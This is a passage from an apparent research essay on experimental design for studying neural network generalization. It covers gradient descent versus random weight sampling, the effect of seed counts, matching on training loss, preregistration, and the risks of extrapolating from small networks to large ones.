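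Using more seeds would also make the comparisons more precise. When Pakman and colleagues trained their deeper network on 30 MNIST images in small batches, its test accuracy averaged 46.2%, with a spread of 10.1 points between runs. With that spread and ten runs per combination, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 4.5 points. With 100 runs per combination, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

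Matching on training loss is harder to get right, because the lower loss that gradient descent reaches may be part of how it improves generalization. The researcher should report the comparison both with and without matching. The unmatched comparison gives the total effect of the search method, while the matched one comes closer to the effect that doesn't depend on the lower loss, subject to the same problems as any mediation analysis.

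Matching is also never exact. Jiang and colleagues tried to stop training every network at a loss of 0.01, but they estimated the loss from a sample of batches, so small differences remained. These differences had a rank correlation of 0.149 with the generalization gap, about twice that of the weight norm.

The researcher should publish the table of predictions before running the experiment, along with the exact measure of flatness and the smallest difference in error that counts. Otherwise, there are too many ways to find a success after seeing the results. If someone tries 16 independent measures that have nothing to do with generalization, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. The best of the 16 pairs of measures that Cheng and colleagues tried are good candidates for a test on new networks, if the researcher decides beforehand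 how far from the minimum to measure sharpness.

### From small networks to large ones

The full experiment is possible only with small networks and training sets, because random sampling is impractical with larger ones. Researchers can still vary the prior, the data and flatness in large networks, so the comparison with random sampling depends most on extrapolation from small ones.

That extrapolation is risky, because the effect of size is unclear even among small networks. Extra width didn't help random sampling in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and it hurts in the simpler model in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* Yet in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the wider network did better than the basic one in five of six cases, though only by 0.8 to 2.4 points. More data doesn't have a steady effect either. For the deeper network on MNIST, gradient descent's lead over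 random sampling was 25.7 points with 30 images, 8.3 with 300 and 12.6 with 600.

Mingard and colleagues found that when the random weights are large, adding layers further weakens the preference for simple functions. A researcher who copied the weight size from a small network to a deep one would therefore change the prior unintentionally and would have to measure it again.

*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) points out that most of the evidence on flatness comes from older kinds of convolutional network and small datasets such as CIFAR-10. It examines CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, by averaging the weights of the original model and a version fine-tuned on a particular task. Overall sharpness did not track how well the averaged models performed on images from a different source, although the sharpness of individual layers tracked it better. Andriushchenko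 and colleagues found several cases in which sharper networks performed better on data from a different source. These results are a reason for caution, but they don't settle how flatness relates to the generalization gap, which concerns new data from the same source.

The best available check is to repeat the experiment at several network sizes and predict the result at the next size before running it. If the effect of the prior or of a push toward flatness keeps matching the predictions as networks grow, there is some reason to expect it in networks too large for random sampling. If the effect shrinks or changes sign, the results explain generalization only in the small networks tested.
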